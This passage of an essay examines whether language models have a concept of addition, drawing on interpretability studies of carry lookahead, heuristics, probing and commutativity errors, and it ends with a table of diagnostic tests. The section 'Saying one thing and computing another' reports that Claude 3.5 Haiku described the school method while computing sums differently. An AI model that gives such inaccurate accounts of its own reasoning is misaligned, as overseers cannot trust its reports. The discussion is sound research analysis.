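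They also probed the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. After extra training on the structure of numbers, a probe could read the last digit of the total 85 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. But the model still got almost no sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those it had trained on. They conclude that better internal information about numbers isn't enough for reliable addition. They also acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate the ability to represent long numerals from the ability to apply the addition procedure to them. That limitation matters because only the second ability would directly concern the rule.

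Another of their experiments separates knowing a rule from carrying it out more clearly. They gave models a word problem and asked for a general formula, such as (a − b − c) × d for the money made by selling eggs at price d when a are laid, b eaten and c baked. The models then had to apply their own formula to a matching problem. When Qwen3-32B had the right formula, it got 181 of 191 answers right with the original numbers, but only 90 with numbers of up to 13 digits. Only the arithmetic had changed, so it would be odd to say that the model had stopped understanding the problem.

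### How small models add

We usually add long numbers from right to left, because each column may need a carry from the one to its right. Language models write the total from left to right, so they have to anticipate any carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they do this by looking just one column ahead.

When a model writes the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, looking one column ahead is enough, because 4 + 9 is more than 9 and so there must be a carry. It isn't enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to only 9, but a carry from the units turns that into 10. A model that uses only the tens has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it starts with 3 instead of 4. It can then get the other digits right by looking one column ahead, and it writes 302 instead of 402.

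Baeumel and colleagues built sets of sums to test this on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The models did well unless the tens digits added up to 9, in which case they had trouble with the first digit of the total. They had trouble even when there was no carry, as in 256 + 142, which we should expect if they can't tell whether there is a carry. While the models were writing the first digit, probes could hardly find the units digit of the total in their activations.

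A further argument in the paper is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using this method should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to most of the rates they measured, which ran from 94.6 to 98.0 percent. They reach this figure by treating all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum, since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to it. For random digits the prediction should be

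0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

so the agreement is looser than it appears. The experiments with specially chosen sums are better evidence.

The method also predicts what wrong answers look like. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time. Most of its wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit. A system that estimated the total as a quantity would more often be off by a little, giving 401 or 403 instead of 402. Looking too few columns ahead for a carry can produce 302 instead.

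A boy who never carries makes a different error. He would get 147 + 293 wrong too, whereas the models handle most carries and fail mainly where a carry has to pass through a 9. The most likely explanation is that they lack some information when they need it, rather than that they have a false belief about carrying. One could test this by asking a model to write the units first, or to work out each column before giving the total.

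*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. Each heuristic is a small rule that applies to certain patterns of numbers. For example, one rule might favour totals in a certain range, and another might favour totals that end in 2. Several such rules together can pick out the right answer, although none of them is a procedure for adding.

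Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found a more orderly progression in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 97 percent of sums with up to six digits right. Probes could first read the form of the sum in earlier layers, carries and the total in middle layers, and the separate digits of the total mostly in later layers. Yan takes this as evidence that the model computes answers instead of remembering them. That is plausible, but the order in which probes can read information doesn't show how the model uses it, and a bag of heuristics might produce the same order.

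He also reports an experiment by Yang Yan and colleagues, published the same year, in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. The models also sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2b consistently did better when the longer number came first.

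If a model gives 4,801 for 85 + 4,716 and 4,791 for 4,716 + 85, it has not computed addition both times, but it might still mean addition by "+". The wrong answer may be a slip, and since the order of the numbers regularly affects the answer, there is probably some interference too. We can test whether the model means addition by showing it both answers. If it responds that they should be the same and works out which is wrong, it accepts the rule that its answers broke. If it finds no conflict, that is evidence against its having our concept of addition.

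Results with new symbols need similar care. Someone who can add may still struggle when a triangle stands for 7 and a star for 4, because he has to remember the code while he calculates. We should therefore let the model translate the symbols into digits first, and if it then succeeds, the code was the obstacle. *Semantic Deception* (2025) uses a related design, placing the same kind of sum in contexts with increasingly distracting meanings. Because the task is still to add, errors that increase with the distraction would point to interference.

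### Saying one thing and computing another

A model's explanation of how it adds may not match how it actually adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the total, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

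So the model's description did not match what had happened inside it. A model could learn to give such a description from text that explains addition, without access to the features that produced its answer. Qwen2.5-7B's answer about decimals may have the same problem. The model wrote that 11 is greater than 8, but it might have chosen 9.11 for another reason and then written a plausible justification. Researchers could check by replacing that sentence with "80 is greater than 11" and seeing whether the model's final choice changes.

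Yet a wrong description of how someone got an answer can still be good evidence about their concept. Suppose Priya remembers that 25 × 4 is 100 and, when a friend asks how she knows, explains that 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 is 100. That isn't how she got the answer, but it shows what she thinks would make it right. Likewise, the school method might be the standard that Claude 3.5 Haiku accepts for addition, even if it doesn't use the method itself. To find out, we would have to check whether it uses that standard elsewhere, such as to find the mistake in someone else's sum or to correct its own. If it never does, its description shows only that it can recite the method.

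### Whether a different method means a different concept

Sun and colleagues compared the parts of Gemma-2-2b that mattered most for sums of different lengths. The sums fell into three groups: those with two numbers of equal length, those in which one number has a single digit, and all others. The model seems to use different methods for these groups, which Sun and colleagues suggest may help explain why it doesn't generalise well.

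People use different methods too. Most adults remember 7 + 5, count on from 49 to get 49 + 2, and work in columns for anything long. We still say they have one concept of addition, because they expect all three methods to give the same number and look for a mistake when the results differ. Gemma-2-2b's use of different methods is therefore compatible with its having one concept of addition, but also with its having none, since unconnected methods might produce the same answers.

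Goldstein and Levinstein point out that stored answers can be enough for representation if that only requires carrying information, but may not be if it requires a robust model of the subject. In the case of addition, if a system had only stored answers, they would cover a limited number of sums, and nothing about the system would favour addition over another function that agrees with it on those sums. A system that remembers single-digit sums and combines them by a procedure doesn't have this problem.

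A method matters to the concept when it determines what would count as a correct answer in new cases. A model might add by looking one column ahead and leaving out the carry whenever that column isn't enough to determine whether there is one. It would correctly output 399 for 147 + 252, but it would output 300 instead of 400 for 147 + 253. Someone could define a function that gives exactly these answers and say that the model means that function by "plus".

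We can test this suggestion by showing the model its two answers. Under Peacocke's second rule for addition, adding one more to a number should make the total one larger. If the model corrects the second total to 400 because it must be one more than 399, it has rejected its own answer for the reason anyone who meant addition would give. If it then corrects other totals by the same reasoning, the different-concept reading has little support left. If it defends 300 and predicts that adding 253 marbles to 147 marbles will make 300, we should take that reading more seriously.

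No such test would satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but an engineer who wants to know whether a model forgets carries, misreads numerals or follows another rule doesn't have to answer him first. She can use these tests:

| Reading | What to expect with decimals | What to expect with addition | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding of a shared concept | 9.11 above 9.9 and 8.12 above 8.7, with trouble in subtraction | One faulty step wherever a sum needs it, such as never carrying | Explain the rule without giving the answer. New problems of the same kind should come out right. |
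| Different concept | The same comparisons, but a sensible answer about 9.11.2 | Definite, repeatable answers that another rule predicts | Compare the answer with counting or measuring. The system should see no conflict, or say that it was answering another question. |
| Random slip | Occasional errors on any pair | Errors in different places each time | Ask the same question again several times. The errors should move or disappear. |
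| Systematic interference | Errors tied to a string or layout, with subtraction often right | Errors tied to length, hidden carries or the form of the numerals | Remove the suspected cause and keep the problem the same. The error should go. |
| No determinate concept | Conflicting answers that no simple rule about wording or topic predicts | Totals that conflict with each other, such as A + B and B + A | Show the conflicting answers together. The system should fail to settle on a standard that it then applies elsewhere. |
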